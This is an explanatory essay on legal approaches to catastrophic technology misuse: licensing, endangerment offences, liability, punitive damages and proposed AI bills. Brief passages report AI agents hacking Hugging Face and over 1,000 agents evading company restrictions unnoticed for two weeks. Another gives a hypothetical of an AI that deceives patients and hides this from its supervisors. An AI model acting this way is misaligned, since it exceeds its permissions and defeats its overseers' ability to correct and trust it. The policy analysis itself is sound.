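# Prior restraint versus after-the-fact punishment for technologies whose misuse could be globally catastrophic

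## Two ways for the law to control a dangerous technology

Governments have two broad ways to control a technology that people could use to do great harm. *Prior control* means any legal measure that applies before harm occurs, such as banning the technology, licensing it or inspecting the people who handle it. *After-the-fact sanctions* are the damages, fines and criminal punishments that courts and officials impose because harm has occurred. A government that relies only on these sanctions leaves people free to build and sell the technology. Most states combine the two approaches. For example, a driver needs a licence and also has to compensate a pedestrian she hits.

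The choice is hardest when a single misuse could do harm on a global scale. In 2022, the US Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The definition is now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*. Congress defined existential risk separately, as the risk of outcomes that would end in human extinction. Neither definition sets a minimum number of deaths or financial loss, so people can disagree about what qualifies, but the statute's examples of threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and dangers from emerging technologies.

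*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) as intentional use to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. The same definition fits other technologies. A globally catastrophic misuse is therefore a use of technology that is meant to cause harm and could set back civilization worldwide. A reactor meltdown caused by bad maintenance does not qualify because nobody intended it, and a faked photograph that humiliates one person does not qualify because the harm is too small. An epidemic that somebody engineers and releases could meet both conditions.

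### One product, from research to harm

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, classified legal interventions by their timing in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003). Some apply before an act, some apply after the act whether or not harm follows, and some apply only after harm.

Suppose a university team is working on a program that predicts how a change in a virus's genes will alter the disease it causes. Vaccine makers want such predictions, but someone who hopes to start an epidemic might want them too.

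While a technology is still being researched, legislators could ban the research outright or classify the results as secret. Scientists can also withhold results voluntarily. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recall that physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One of those papers reported that carbon would work well in a reactor as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons. German scientists, misled by their own faulty measurements, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. But much of the underlying science had already been published, so withholding papers could protect only the later steps.

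Next the team writes a paper and prepares to post its code. An official could order the researchers not to publish, or a court could issue an *injunction*, an order to do or stop doing something, which the court can punish people for disobeying. Because an order at this stage may stop speech, it faces the strongest constitutional objections in the United States.

A company now uses the method to build a product. *Licensing* forbids an activity until an official approves it, and can require approval at more than one step. Mark and Scher give three American examples. Aviation regulators approve the design of an aircraft and, separately, the manufacture of copies. Nuclear regulators require a permit to construct a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. Drug regulators review a medicine after laboratory and clinical research, and continue to monitor its safety once it is on sale.

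Two milder measures are easy to confuse with a licence. Under a *waiting period*, the company gives notice, waits a fixed number of days and may then go ahead unless somebody objects. Under licensing, by contrast, an unanswered application keeps the product off the market. Legislators can also impose a *required test* on its own, in which case the company must run it and hand over the result but needs nobody's permission to proceed, or they can make passing it a condition of a licence.

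A company that keeps a program on its own computers and lets customers send in questions can check who they are, refuse certain requests and cut off anyone who behaves suspiciously. If it lets customers download the program, it loses most of that power. Anderljung and Hazell cite early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image-generating program, whose safety filter a user could disable by removing a few lines of code. A regulator who wants the supplier to screen customers therefore has to act before customers can download the program.

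Once the stranger has the program, he still needs biological materials, equipment and some skill, and officials can restrict those even when the software is widely available. Anderljung and Hazell point out that the export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, similarly focus more on access to the chemicals and their ingredients than on information about toxicity. Police who learn of the stranger's plan can also arrest him before he carries it out.

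If nobody stops him and people fall ill, doctors and health officials try to contain the outbreak, and the courts deal with those responsible. *Damages* are money that a wrongdoer pays to the victim, while a *fine* goes to the state. Prison takes away liberty and, while it lasts, much of the opportunity to offend again. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm. It is ordinarily based on fault, so victims have to prove carelessness, for instance by showing that a prudent company would have asked who its customers were. *Strict liability* is a duty to pay for harm one causes even without carelessness, but victims must still connect the company to their injury. Courts sometimes add *punitive damages*, a sum beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter.

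### Punishing a risk that came to nothing

Some laws fall between requiring permission beforehand and requiring payment afterwards. They punish a risky act even if it caused no harm. Drunk driving is a familiar example, since a police officer can stop a drunk driver without waiting for a crash. Shavell's examples are a gunman who shoots at someone and misses, and a hotel that operates without the sprinklers a safety rule requires. The state can punish the gunman, and it can fine the hotel even if there is no fire.

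Some of these offences depend on what the person meant to do. Under section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code, a template for American legislators, a person can be guilty of an attempt after taking a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. The stranger with the virus program could therefore be guilty when he assembles his equipment, long before he has anything to release. The prosecutor has to prove the stranger's purpose, which is difficult when each piece of equipment also has an innocent use.

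Recklessness, meaning the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, is enough for other offences. Pennsylvania's *Recklessly endangering another person* makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury. An official commentary that the court quoted in *State v. Smith* explains how such an offence relates to similar ones: reckless conduct is manslaughter if it kills, assault if it injures, and endangerment if it does neither. The same conduct can therefore lead to any of the three charges, depending on chance.

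Workplace safety law goes further in the same direction. The Sentencing Council's guideline on *Organisations: breach of duty of employer*, which judges use in England and Wales, states that these offences concern failures to manage risk and require no proof of harm. English prosecutors secured a conviction on that basis against the trustees of the Science Museum after an inspection of cooling towers on one of their buildings found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, although nobody had caught the disease.

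Offences of this kind are a form of prior control, because officials can enforce them before anyone is harmed. However, they still leave people to decide for themselves whether to act, without asking permission and at the risk of prosecution. Licensing also depends on such offences. Inspectors can shut down a power station but cannot watch every laboratory, so the law usually makes unlicensed work a crime.

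Their coverage is patchy. According to *Criminalizing Endangerment*, English and American law have no general offence of exposing others to a danger that never materializes, only specific ones. If the invented company sells its program to anyone who wants it and breaks no specific safety rule, a prosecutor may struggle to find a crime to charge. Legislators who want to punish careless release before an attack will usually have to specify in advance what careful release requires.

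### Two meanings of "prior restraint"

The narrower legal term *prior restraint* comes from the history of printing. England once licensed every press and printer, and nobody could lawfully publish without prior approval from the state or church. That system expired in 1695, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*.

Some seventy years later the jurist William Blackstone, in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69), gave the classic statement of what had replaced it. Liberty of the press, he wrote, "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications". Anyone could publish his opinions, but he had to take the consequences if what he published was mischievous or illegal. Blackstone objected that licensing makes one man's prejudices the measure of every disputed question in learning, religion and government. He argued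 that a trial after publication leaves the writer's will free and punishes only the abuse of it.

This freedom was limited, because a country could meet Blackstone's definition and still jail its critics. He accepted punishment for blasphemous and seditious writing, and he thought it did not matter in a criminal prosecution for libel whether the words were true. The king had long used such prosecutions to silence dissenters, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *William Blackstone*.

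His argument also rests on the factual premise that anyone who abuses the press will be suitably punished. Once enforcement made this plain, he claimed, the old excuse that censorship prevented daily abuse of the press would lose its force. The premise is plausible enough for libel, because the printer can usually be prosecuted and the victim is still alive. Much of the dispute over dangerous technology is about whether it holds for an engineered epidemic.

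Modern American courts use the phrase much as Blackstone did. The Supreme Court's 1993 definition, which Kennedy (2022) quotes in *Prior Restraints on Speech*, covers administrative and judicial orders that forbid certain communications before they take place, with injunctions against speech as the classic example. Commentators on technology often mean something broader. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026), wrote that the White House was considering a "prior restraint regime", meaning that anyone who wanted to release a highly capable AI model would have to ask permission. Drug approval is a prior restraint in this broader sense but not in the legal sense, which applies only to speech.

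### Mill on the sale of poisons

Blackstone argued that the law should leave private opinion alone and punish its publication, borrowing the comparison that a man may keep poisons in his closet but may not sell them publicly as cordials. A century later, the philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed the sale of actual poisons in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859).

Mill wrote that nobody disputes that government may take precautions against crime as well as punish it, and that anyone who sees another person plainly preparing a crime may step in. But he judged the preventive power "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish. Almost any legitimate freedom makes some offence easier, so an official who wants to restrict a freedom can nearly always find a plausible reason.

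Mill argued that the state would be right to ban the manufacture and sale of poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also want poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers affects these buyers too. Mill objected to such restrictions because they infringe the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. He accepted warning labels, since no buyer could wish not to know that a substance is poisonous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because it would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain for legitimate uses.

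Mill recommended that sellers of poisons keep a register. The seller would write down the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the exact quality and quantity sold, and would ask the purpose and record the answer. If the buyer had no prescription, the rules might also require a third person to be present. Mill took the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who used the term "preappointed evidence" for records that the law requires people to create in case a dispute or a crime comes later. The register would delay an honest buyer by a few minutes but would stop a poisoner from buying anonymously.

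The register is a prior control, since it applies to every sale before anyone dies, but it works by making later punishment more certain. Anderljung and Hazell propose a similar measure for companies that offer text-generating AI systems. A company could make its system's output traceable, either by hiding a statistical pattern in the wording or by keeping a database of the output, so that police with a warrant could find the user. They concede that rewording the text with another system might remove the pattern.

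Mill's solution suits murderers who fear punishment and poisons that kill a few people at a time. It gives much less protection against someone who does not mind being caught, or against a weapon whose first use is catastrophic. Software is harder still to control this way, because a buyer can copy a file and pass it on without the second transfer being registered. Mill did leave room for stricter rules, since his case against a ban depends on how much innocent use there is to protect, and that varies between technologies.

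### The supplier and the misuser

In Mill's shop, the seller and the poisoner are different people. The same is often true of advanced technology, because building a powerful tool usually takes far more resources than using one. Anderljung and Hazell note that building an AI model requires specialized computing equipment, data, algorithmic insight and talented staff. The misuser needs access to the finished model and any other materials the plan requires. The supplier therefore tends to be a known firm with an address, some assets and a lawful market, and it gains nothing from an attack. The misuser may be anonymous, penniless or out of reach abroad. Governments are the main exception, since they can build a tool and misuse it themselves.

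Officials can usually identify the supplier before release, so prior control falls mainly on the firm and, through it, on all its honest customers. A restriction may therefore prevent more good use than bad, a balance Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Criminal punishment mainly targets the misuser, who intended the harm. Liability can also reach the supplier, but a court must then decide how far a company should be held responsible for someone else's crime.

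## The case for acting before the harm

Blackstone assumed that the courts could suitably punish anyone who abused the freedom to publish. The case for prior control starts from harms for which a similar assumption about technology would be false. Its defenders put it in different ways, but most versions draw on five premises:

1. Nobody can undo the worst harms or compensate the victims.
2. After the worst harms, there may be no court left to punish anyone.
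3. A court cannot take more from a wrongdoer than the wrongdoer owns.
4. Some people will misuse a technology whatever the penalty.
5. A society cannot learn by trial and error when a single error is final.
6. Therefore, if misuse of a technology could do harm on that scale, the law has to act before the harm.

### Harm that nobody can repair

A global catastrophe differs from smaller disasters because it leaves too few people who could pay for the damage. Car crashes also cause deaths that money cannot undo, yet governments let people drive and make careless drivers pay. After a crash, insurers spread the loss over thousands of drivers who did not crash. After an earthquake, a government taxes the unharmed regions to rebuild the ruined one. Both methods need a large group of people who escaped the harm and have resources to spare.

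A big enough disaster leaves no group able to help the others. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (more than 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. A disaster that barely met the US Congress's looser definition of global catastrophic risk might leave most countries able to help the rest.

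The speed of a harm matters as well as its size. Bostrom imagines global warming several times worse than the real one, and thinks governments could still hold polluters accountable after the fact, because dangerous emissions take time to build up and the world could tolerate a few polluters escaping. An engineered epidemic might allow no such margin for delay or escape, since a single release could cause all of the harm.

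### A world without courts

Fines and prison sentences depend on working courts and police. A disaster that destroyed these would also remove the threat of punishment, and anyone planning such a disaster would know that.

Only the most extreme catastrophe would leave no court to punish the offender. Courts kept working through the Covid-19 pandemic, often by video, although the disease killed millions of people. In most imaginable attacks, courts would survive but be unable to punish the offender, because he died in the attack, left no trace or has a foreign government's protection.

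The penalty a careless company can expect rises with the harm it might do, but drops to zero if that harm would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to enforce a penalty. Its executives would still have some reason to be careful, since their own lives would be at stake. But if they weigh only their own lives and their families' against a large profit, they ignore the risk to several billion other people.

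### The limit of what a wrongdoer owns

Lawyers call a defendant *judgment-proof* if it owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause. Even a very rich company is judgment-proof if that harm is a global catastrophe.

Suppose a company has $10 billion, and there is a 1% chance that a criminal will use its product to do $1 trillion of harm. For $1 billion, the company could add safeguards that cut the chance to 0.5%. Suppose also that the courts are certain to hold the company responsible for everything the criminal does.

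| | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the attack | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| Expected harm to society | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Company's expected liability | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

Spending $1 billion on the safeguards gains society $5 billion but saves the company only $50 million, so liability alone gives the company no reason to buy them.

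A stricter court would not help. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) describes a test of carelessness from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is at fault for leaving out a precaution that costs less than the expected harm. This company plainly fails the test, and a court would order it to pay in full. But the court could collect only the $10 billion, including any punitive damages.

The company would need about $200 billion at risk before the safeguards paid for themselves, since half a percent of $200 billion is $1 billion. Some AI developers are worth more than that, but much of a company's value is its share price, which would collapse after a catastrophe, when victims needed compensation. Larger harms would exceed what any company could pay. Prison is the one sanction that does not depend on wealth, and it may deter an executive whom bankruptcy would not, but prosecutors usually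 have to prove that the executive was personally at fault.

A regulator could order the company to buy the safeguards, but the regulator would have to know that they exist and halve the risk to do so sensibly. The company is likely to know more about both.

### People whom punishment does not deter

Bostrom uses the phrase "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He suggests that their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen. Few people are like this, but he points out that two organized groups, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

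Small individual risks can add up to a large one. Suppose that 10,000 people have access to a technology, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of using it to cause a catastrophe. Each person then has a 0.99999 chance of not causing one that year. The chance that none of them does is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one catastrophic misuse is about 9.5% a year.

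Now suppose that the threat of punishment deters nine in ten would-be attackers, which would be an impressive success for the criminal law. The yearly chance would still be about 1%, and over ten years it would add up to 9.5%, the same as the chance in a single year without deterrence. If the technology became cheaper and ten times as many people had access to it, the yearly chance would return to its original level.

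The figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The example also treats people as acting independently, although one attack might inspire others. But the same arithmetic applies to licensing. If officials screened out only half of the dangerous people, the yearly chance would be about 4.9%, higher than with punishment. Licensing does much better if it cuts the number of people with access. With 100 people instead of 10,000, the yearly chance is about 0.1%, before counting any deterrence from punishment.

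Bostrom is more pessimistic about reducing the number of willing attackers. A new weapon might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats these possibilities as roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could therefore be anything from one to many hundreds. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one, and Bostrom estimates that it would reduce the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. Deterring nine in ten is a little over three halvings, so on his reasoning it would remove roughly a sixth to a third of the risk. It removes nearly nine-tenths in the example above because attackers there are so rare that most years have none, whereas Bostrom is considering weapons so easy to use that many people would try.

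For such weapons he concludes that deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every attacker. Licensing suppliers would not help much either. He imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery, and governments cannot license a material as common as glass. He thinks *preventive policing* could work, which means watching people closely enough to stop anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction.

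In his illustration, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software examines the recordings, and an officer reviews anything suspicious and can send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. It would have to exist before the danger appeared, because a blogger might explain how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving only hours or days to respond. Governments might keep the system on standby until it was needed.

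Bostrom does not recommend this system, and he says he is not judging whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. He names several drawbacks, including that it could protect despots from rebellion, but hardly discusses them. For technologies that still depend on scarce equipment or skills, he suggests much milder measures, such as background checks for laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own machines.

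### When the first error is final

Governments often make safety rules in response to disasters. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, the deadliest aviation accident at the time. Congress passed its main banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, by which time unemployment had already peaked at 10%. Mark and Scher argue that waiting for a disaster may be fatal with an AI system that exceeds general human intelligence, because humanity might not recover to learn from it.

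Experts also make mistakes that only a trial reveals. Before Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1942, scientists on the American bomb project had calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Bostrom remarks that we were lucky that the Castle Bravo calculation was the wrong one, and not the calculation about the atmosphere.

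*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, was an early application of this reasoning to AI misuse. They gave three reasons not to wait for harm from the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly to many people. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to government, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licensing.

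Still, big errors may come after smaller ones. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, members of Congress from both parties responded with a range of bills. The incident was serious but not catastrophic, so lawmakers could learn from it. The premise about final errors therefore applies most clearly to a technology whose first serious misuse is also its worst.

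Bostrom argues against relying on warnings, because a warning may not be enough. His example is the Cold War, when the danger of nuclear war was obvious to both sides but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Disarmament required governments to agree with each other, though, and a government acting within its own borders can move faster.

### Posner's attempt to put a price on catastrophe

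Even if all this is right, it does not settle how much a government should give up for safety. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic study of law, tried to answer that question in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He thought the institutions best placed to help were failing. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he complains that law does little to control such risks and that lawyers may even increase them by exaggerating how much fighting terrorism harms civil liberties.

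Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, treats a rare disaster as an average yearly loss. A tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills an average of 2,500 a year, and a warning system is worth having if it prevents many of those deaths at a moderate yearly cost. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives but would usually cost too much.

Nobody has a century of records for engineered epidemics, so Posner worked backwards from spending. He divided what a government spends each year on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. For a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans, he assumed a loss of $1 quadrillion ($1,000 trillion). The United States was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention, which implies a yearly probability of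 two in a million. Posner believed the true probability was much higher and concluded that the country should do more.

Parson, a law professor who reviewed the book, agrees that these risks deserve more effort but finds the method nearly useless for deciding what to do. The method compares total spending with total loss, but the useful comparison is between the next dollar spent and the safety it would buy. Even for a terrible disaster, the right amount to spend would be zero if nothing could reduce the risk.

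The answers can also flip when the inputs change. Posner considered a particle accelerator in New York State that some people feared might destroy the Earth. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion and put the chance of it at 1 in 10 million a year, which turned the project's net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million. European scientists had calculated that the risk was at most 1 in 500 million. Parson shows that with their figure the danger costs only $10 million, and the accelerator is worth building.

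Posner also wanted new institutions to control research in advance. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) quotes a hostile reviewer who says these would include a "science court" of experts to examine dangerous government projects and a federal board with power to forbid research. The reviewer objects that people disagree about risk for political reasons, and that experts cannot settle those disagreements for them. The accelerator example partly supports this objection, because whoever chooses the probability largely decides the case.

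Parson also argues that defenders of civil liberties have their own reason to want prevention, because a government would probably respond to a catastrophic attack with restrictions far harsher than any now under discussion. But he does not think the advocates of security have shown that the public can trust them with wider powers.

### The duty to prevent harm to other countries

An epidemic spreads beyond the country that failed to prevent it, and most of its victims would have no vote in that country. International law has a rule for cross-border harm, although it developed around pollution.

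The rule goes back to a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, Canada, whose sulphur fumes drifted into the United States and damaged crops and trees. An international tribunal ruled in 1941 that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that sends fumes into another state and causes serious injury there. The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It awarded damages and also set rules for how the smelter had to operate in future.

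The first premise of the case for prior control is that compensation often cannot restore what existed before an accident. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts statements of international law, made this point in explaining its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of significant harm. Under them, states should assess the risk, notify the countries that might suffer, and require prior authorization, which amounts to licensing.

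States have not turned the articles into a treaty. The articles also concern harm through physical consequences, and it is unclear whether releasing a computer program would count if a criminal later used it to make a virus.

The International Court of Justice reaffirmed the general duty in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It concluded that states must use the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. The opinion does not bind states, but it is an authoritative interpretation of law that does bind them. The duty requires diligence, so a state that takes proper care has met it even if harm follows. Governments therefore retain much of the freedom to choose how to prevent harm. If a government neglects the duty, the usual remedy is to seek reparation from it, which often means waiting until the harm has occurred.

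### The proposal to ban superintelligent AI

The most drastic use of the argument in American politics is a bill to ban *artificial superintelligence*, broadly, AI that surpasses human abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. Sanders's office justified the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* by pointing to AI systems that had escaped their developers' control. In one incident, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had got around the company's restrictions.

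The bill's sponsors mainly fear machines that nobody can control, which is a different danger from misuse. But Casar also warned of superintelligence in the hands of "the wrong humans", and said the bill would halt work on AI that can develop biological or chemical weapons.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

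A ban of this kind may be easier to enforce than a ban on engineered viruses. The leading AI companies are few, well known and anxious to stay in business, so the threat of dissolution should deter them. That threat would have less effect on a foreign government, which is why the sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements.

Deciding what the ban covers would be harder. Sanders and Casar's first summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The summary reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The change could determine whether a system that only matches human performance is legal.

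According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so official approval could reassure the public without making anyone safer. This is a reason to prefer a halt over case-by-case licensing. But the same uncertainty would complicate a halt, because officials would still have to judge when a system had crossed the prohibited threshold.

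The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar renewed his call for a ban on 30 November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

### Precaution against precaution

People can cite caution as a reason to stop developing superintelligence, because they fear the technology, or to hurry, because they fear that a dictatorship will build it first. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow development but opposes a pause, partly because he shares the fear about dictatorships.

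This is a familiar problem with the *precautionary principle*, which holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) attacked its strongest form, which demands regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He argued that it "leads in no directions at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk.

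Every option for handling the program that predicts how genetic changes alter a virus carries risk. If the company releases it, an attacker may use it. If officials delay it, people may die waiting for a vaccine. If they ban it, the research may move to a country with weaker safeguards. A rule that forbids every risky option would forbid all three. Sunstein argues that people overlook this problem partly because of "system neglect", the failure to consider the wider effects of regulation.

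In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) still defended a narrower form of precaution, arguing that it makes sense to guard against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gave three grounds. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Second, politicians tend to delay when the costs of acting come now and the benefits come much later. Third, under uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, nobody can calculate an expected loss as they can under risk, where the probabilities are known. This makes it more reasonable to concentrate on the worst outcome.

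The narrower rule clearly favors one option when only the other could end in catastrophe. People might die because of a three-month delay while experts test the virus program. Those deaths would be irreversible, but the delay is unlikely to set back civilization, whereas letting anyone download the program might. A permanent ban is harder to defend this way because it could leave the world without a vaccine in a natural pandemic. Bostrom's surveillance system could also lead to catastrophe if the wrong government inherits it.

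Sunstein's objection therefore defeats the principle that officials should forbid whatever they cannot prove safe, but it leaves the argument that liability and punishment are inadequate largely intact. The company in the earlier example would still have too little reason to buy safeguards, and some attackers would still ignore the threat of prison. However, anyone who proposes an early measure must account for the harm it may cause.

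### Early action without a licence

Many measures taken before harm occurs do not require companies to get permission to sell a product. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to shut down their systems. The Frontier Act, introduced the same month, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's description of the two bills includes no general requirement that developers get approval before release.

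Governments can also prepare for an attack without restricting the technology. Bostrom favours speeding up protective inventions, such as better ways to detect outbreaks, so that they arrive before the weapons they guard against. Posner's example of tsunami warnings follows similar logic. The warnings can save lives without stopping the wave, but only if the system is built beforehand.

These measures suit different technologies. A shutdown switch does little once customers can download the program. Early detection helps more against a slow epidemic than a fast one. If a disaster would be too large to repair and punishment would not prevent it, some safeguard has to work before the harm occurs. A defender of licensing must also show that officials can recognize a dangerous product when a company applies for approval, and that no less restrictive measure would prevent the same disaster.

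## The case for liability and punishment after the fact

Officials who license a dangerous product first have to recognize the danger. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, doubts they can do this well for artificial intelligence, because most of the people who understand the leading models work for the companies that build them. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes relying mainly on *tort law*, the law under which injured people sue for damages.

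A company that releases a powerful AI model keeps the profits, while strangers bear much of the risk. Economists usually recommend making whoever creates such a risk pay for it. Weil argues that a tax does this well for greenhouse gases, because the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly easy to estimate and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. He thinks liability suits AI better, because nobody can say in advance how much risk a developer's decision adds, but victims can often trace the harm to a particular system once it has happened.

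Liability also works when people disagree about the size of the danger, as Weil (2025) argues in *The case for AI liability*. Legislators who write a safety rule have to estimate the risk, at least roughly, to decide how strict the rule should be. A law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause doesn't require that estimate, because the amount they pay depends on how much harm occurs. Companies that expect to pay also have a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of, and to keep looking after release, whereas a company with a licence has little reason to do more than the licence requires.

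In 2024 Anthropic told California legislators that it preferred deterrence to enforcement before any harm occurred, as Weil recounts in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would pay only after a catastrophe, and only if its safety plan had fallen short of best practice. Weil objects that best practice may not be good enough, and that after the largest catastrophes nobody could collect damages. He instead proposes combining strict liability, a new use of punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

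### Liability without proof of carelessness

American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries that result, however careful he was. Weil would apply the same rule to training and releasing *frontier models*, those at or near the highest capability of their time.

He thinks courts applying ordinary negligence law consider too few of a defendant's decisions. If the driver of a heavy SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether she was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether her trip was worth the risk or whether she needed such a large vehicle. By the same logic, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that users could get around the safeguards.

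Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court said a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug at all if it should know the drug is too harmful for anyone to use. He expects juries to have little sympathy for a developer that releases a dangerous model and then argues that nobody knew how to make it safe.

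He also thinks strict liability works worse than negligence for the largest harms. Suppose a developer that owns less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under a negligence rule, a jury might find that the company took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, and it would then owe nothing.

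Another objection to strict liability is its cost. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance or similar cover. Strict liability would make companies buy a second layer of insurance for the same injuries, and they would pass the cost on in their prices. This objection matters more for everyday accidents than for an epidemic that would overwhelm both layers.

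Weil helped design Rhode Island bill SB 358, which would make developers liable, without proof of carelessness, when a model does something that would be a tort if a human did it. The rule would apply only if the user neither intended nor could have foreseen the behaviour, so it would cover a model that steals identities on its own but not one that a terrorist uses to make a weapon.

### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

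Weil calls a risk *uninsurable* if the harm would be too large for any company or insurer to cover. He proposes that courts make a company pay for such a risk before that harm occurs, when a smaller accident shows that the company was taking the risk.

Weil's example is an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. Some patients fall seriously ill and sue. The system has done limited harm, but a system willing to deceive its supervisors might have done far more. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that larger danger. The same approach could apply to misuse, for example if a customer used the virus-prediction program to make a pathogen that infected three people and then died out.

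Suppose that releasing the program carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $1 billion. If every such release led to a smaller accident and a lawsuit, the court could add $1 billion to the damages each time. If only one release in five did, the court would have to add $5 billion each time. A company deciding whether to release would then expect to pay $1 billion, which is the cost of the risk it is creating.

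An accident may have many victims, so Weil needs a rule for dividing the money. His formula, which he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one victim receives.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm, here $1 billion.
- CP is that victim's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total harm of a payable size that the company's conduct could be expected to cause.
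- EP is an *elasticity*, a measure of how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the payable harms.

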